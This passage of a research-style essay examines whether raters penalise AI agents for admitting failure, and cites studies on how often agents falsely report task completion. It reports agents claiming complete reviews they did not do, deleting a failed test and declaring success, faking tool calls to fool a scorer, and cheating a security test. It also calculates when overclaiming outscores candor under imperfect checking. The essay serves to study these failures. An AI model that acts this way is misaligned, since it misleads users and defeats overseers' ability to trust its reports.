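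In a larger comparison, Advani gave five judges naturally occurring failures, some with an honest closing message and some with a false claim of success. For a random pair with one of each, the judges rated the honest run as the more likely failure 70 to 82% of the time, although both had failed. This preference persisted when Advani removed the closing message, and even when Advani removed everything the agent had written. The honest runs must therefore have looked more like failures in other ways, perhaps because the agent had visibly given up or handed the customer over. Unlike the rewrite test, this comparison can't isolate a penalty on candor from those other differences.

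*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents. The judges accepted more failed runs when researchers changed only the agent's account of its reasoning. People who check carefully may do better. *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, includes a failed run whose record reads like that of a completed task. Several automated judges accepted the run, but the human label was "fail".

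*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) provides the closest evidence from people. Annotators labeled 3,600 responses that six models gave after a failure. With no reporting policy, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. A transparency policy cut this to 9.3%, and a stricter policy that required structured evidence cut it to 0.8%. The share of responses that annotators considered useful rose from 74.9% with no policy to 89.2% with the first policy and 98.8% with the stricter one. People who know that a task failed therefore don't seem to find candid reports less useful. However, part of the increase may come from the labeling rules, if they prevented a false claim from counting as useful.

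### Four differences from a chat answer

A status report describes events the agent could usually observe. A model may have good reason to hedge about the date of a treaty, but an agent that writes "I think the tests pass" could have run them. Raters would be right to mark that hedge down, so the penalty on hedging should be stronger in status reports. An agent can admit failure without hedging, though, as in "Two of the five tests still fail." In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, people disliked advisers who sounded unsure but not those who gave precise probabilities, which suggests that a precise account of a failure should escape much of the penalty.

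Applying these findings to agent status reports assumes that the agent noticed the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure. Agents that received the signal reported the failure honestly.

Being able to check a report should make raters penalize candor less. Anyone with the files can rerun the tests, and Sah and colleagues found that confidence backfires once people learn that an adviser was wrong. But raters need more than the report itself to check it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs by a customer-support agent and gave an automated judge only the request and the final reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge could not distinguish the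 faulty run from the correct one. When the same model had the whole run and instructions to check each step, it caught every fault of this kind and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. A person who reads only the final message can't detect such faults either. Even with access to the code, the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong programs.

A failed task is also a worse result than a finished one, so some of the rating gap between candid and success-framed reports is fair. A rater who compares an agent that passed nine tests with one that passed ten should prefer the second. In ordinary preference data, the penalty for admitting failure will therefore look larger than any bias behind it. But when raters learn about a failure only from the report, they mark down an agent that admits it and give full marks to one that doesn't mention the same failure. Training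 on those scores rewards concealment, even though each rater judged reasonably on the information available.

Finally, an agent's admission of failure may come with useful partial work, which should weaken raters' penalty. A chat assistant that admits it can't do a task usually leaves the user with nothing, but an agent that gets nine of ten tests to pass has done most of the job, and the user can see from its admission where to continue.

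### When overclaiming pays: an illustration

A made-up example shows how these differences interact. Suppose an agent passes nine of ten tests, and raters score its report from 1 to 7. A candid report scores 4. A false claim that all ten tests pass scores 6 if nobody checks it and 1 if the rater exposes it. If raters expose the claim with probability q, its average score is

6(1 − q) + 1 × q = 6 − 5q

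This equals the candid report's score of 4 when

q = (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 40%

Overclaiming is the better strategy when raters expose false claims less often than that. The exposure rate can be much lower than the rate of checking. Raters who check 60% of reports and catch half of the false claims in them expose only 30%. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people paid for feedback on about 13% of a confident adviser's answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers rejected about half of the trained model's wrong programs, which would be just enough to reach the required rate.

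An exposed claim already gets the lowest score, 1, so developers can't penalize it further on this scale. They can instead lower the break-even rate by raising the score for candor. If the candid report scored 5, the rate would fall to 20%. If harsher raters gave it 2, the rate would rise to 80%.

Even perfect checking may not be enough when a reward model stands between the raters and the agent. A reward model that reads only the report can't tell a true "all ten tests pass" from a false one, so it learns the average score for both. Suppose that 80% of such reports are true and score 6, and that raters expose every false one. The average is then

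0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5

which is still above 4. The reward model would favor candor only if more than 40% of these success claims were false. To avoid this, developers have to give the reward model the test results as well as the report.

### How often agents overstate completion

Estimates of how often agents overclaim range from about 2% to 80%, mostly because researchers count different things. The highest come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran nearly every pairing of model and task 20 times. The prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, tool records showed that the agent had missed at least one file, meaning it had seen none of that file's distinctive lines. Claude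 Opus 4.8 then classified what the agent told the user about its coverage.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of those: admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
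| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues count the last two columns together as misleading, which gives the 80% figure. The explicit false claims are the stronger evidence, since an agent can sometimes do a good review without opening every file. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file.

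These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers built large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Agents that admitted a gap missed 77% of the planted defects, more than agents that overclaimed. In ordinary preference data, raters could therefore prefer the overclaiming runs because they missed fewer defects, and a simple comparison would make that look like a dislike of honesty.

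In everyday use the rates are lower. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. A single faulty technical explanation was enough for a report to count. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, counted only severe cases and found that agents misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then declared the conversion complete. The two studies drew partly on the same collection of conversations, so much of the difference probably comes from how serious a problem had to be to count.

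The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 includes a test of whether the model summarizes its coding work honestly. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs. The two figures have different denominators and come from different tasks, but improvement on one test evidently doesn't guarantee honest reports on another.

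Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. It adds that Anthropic says little about how much this changes behavior, or in which direction.

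Overstatement is also common outside coding. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The chance of being caught may deter false claims, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that most agents usually concealed a failed download from the user, and that many created a substitute file. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), 8.7% of responses from chatbots without tools claimed an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder.

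When agents' status reports are wrong, they mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Raters can therefore generally believe an admission and should reserve their checking for claims of success.

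### What causes agents to overclaim

Human preference is a plausible cause of overstated agent status reports, but there is no direct evidence for it. Raters miss more errors in assertive text, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong work after the model was trained on imitated human approval. Smyth and colleagues infer that a report that admits partial coverage may get a lower rating than one that claims completeness, but they did not test this. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot learned to make false claims that the customer couldn't check, but a language model played the customer.

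The evidence is better for automated rewards. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. This appears to be the closest any developer has come to tracing overclaiming to its source. No developer appears to have publicly traced it to human ratings.

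A more extreme case comes from an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. According to the evaluation group METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls. In a milder example from Yang and colleagues, a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making its predictions more accurate.

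Right-or-wrong grading directly favors overclaiming only if the grader reads the report and believes it. A test that only runs the code gives failed work the same zero whether the report is candid or false. Honesty could still disappear by accident under a reward that ignores the report. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on number puzzles and programming exercises. Over 20 runs, the models' use of a neutral phrase, unrelated to failure, ended anywhere from 0 to 90%. Removing the negative training signal from failed attempts did not detectably make disclosure of failure more stable. Rewarding disclosure directly could restore it, but only while the model still sometimes disclosed failures. This kind of drift would better explain why an agent fails to mention a gap in its work than why it makes an explicit false claim.

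Imitation of training text is the least tested explanation. People write change summaries and customer-service messages mostly when the work is done, so a model imitating them would tend to end with "successfully completed". The chatbots in *Empty Commitments* that claimed to have set reminders without any tools fit this pattern. So does a result in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where adding one sentence on how to report a failure cut dishonest responses about tenfold. The ease of this correction suggests that many agents were following a default script and had no strong tendency to conceal. But an instruction can also override a habit learned from rewards, so the result doesn't rule out the other causes.

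One comparison counts slightly against imitation as the explanation. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, the small, older Llama 3.1 8B falsely claimed success in 6% of responses without a reporting policy, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps later training or the kinds of answer a weaker model gives. Researchers could test imitation more directly by giving a base model and its trained version the same unfinished runs and asking both to write the report.

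Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't assume a preference for false reports. If training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does what it reports, training never rewards doing the work separately from claiming to have done it. The two differ only later, on longer or more tedious tasks. This would also explain why OpenAI's correction did not solve the problem. The GPT-5.6 models, released after the correction, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Training on impossible tasks may teach an agent to admit when it couldn't do something, but not when it stopped early.

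### Whether the penalty carries over

The findings may carry over to status reports because a rater who sees only the final message has to rely on the agent's account, as most raters of chat answers do. A confident false account is more attractive than an honest one and less likely to prompt a check. As the break-even example shows, this matters even if raters don't dislike honesty, as long as they seldom discover failures themselves.

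The findings may carry over less well because a candid report can be direct and specific, while many of the chat results concern answers that were vague or missing. Users of coding agents also dislike false claims once they discover them. In Yang and colleagues' cases, 40% of users' messages about a disputed claim expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The first figure is inflated because the researchers selected cases in which a user objected, but it was still 31% when they excluded the first objection. If such users rated the whole session rather than just the first report, they might penalize overclaiming heavily. But the disputes took an average of 4.3 further turns to resolve, so a rating collected straight after the report would miss them.

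The two main findings about chat answers probably don't carry over equally. The penalty on hedged wording barely applies to a plain statement that a test failed. Raters' tendency to miss errors in assertive text is more likely to carry over, because an agent's run can be long and a report that presents it as a success doesn't show them where to look for errors. The findings should therefore carry over most when raters see only the report, and least when they also see reliable test results.

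An experiment could separate a dislike of admitted failure from simple ignorance of it:

1. Researchers collect several hundred partly successful agent runs, and verify what each one achieved.
2. They write two reports for each run, equal in length and detail, which differ only in whether they admit the unfinished part. A third version admits it in hedged language.
3. They mix in successful runs with accurate reports, so that raters can't assume that every claim of success is false.
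4. Each rater sees one version of a run and scores it from 1 to 7. One group gets only the report, another also gets the files and ten minutes to check them, and a third gets the verified test results.

Raters should score one report at a time, because seeing two contradictory reports side by side would reveal that one is false. If the candid version scores lower only when the test results are hidden, raters lack information, and developers can solve this by giving them the results. If it scores lower even when raters have the results, they dislike the admission itself. If only the hedged version scores lower, raters are penalizing the wording rather than the candor.

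Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's scores and evaluate it on new runs, giving it the test results if that group's raters had them. This would show whether better-informed raters are enough to make candor raise an agent's reward. Researchers couldn't learn from this why today's agents overclaim, because that depends on the rewards their developers used. Only the developers can examine those rewards, for instance by retraining the same agent with and without the human ratings.
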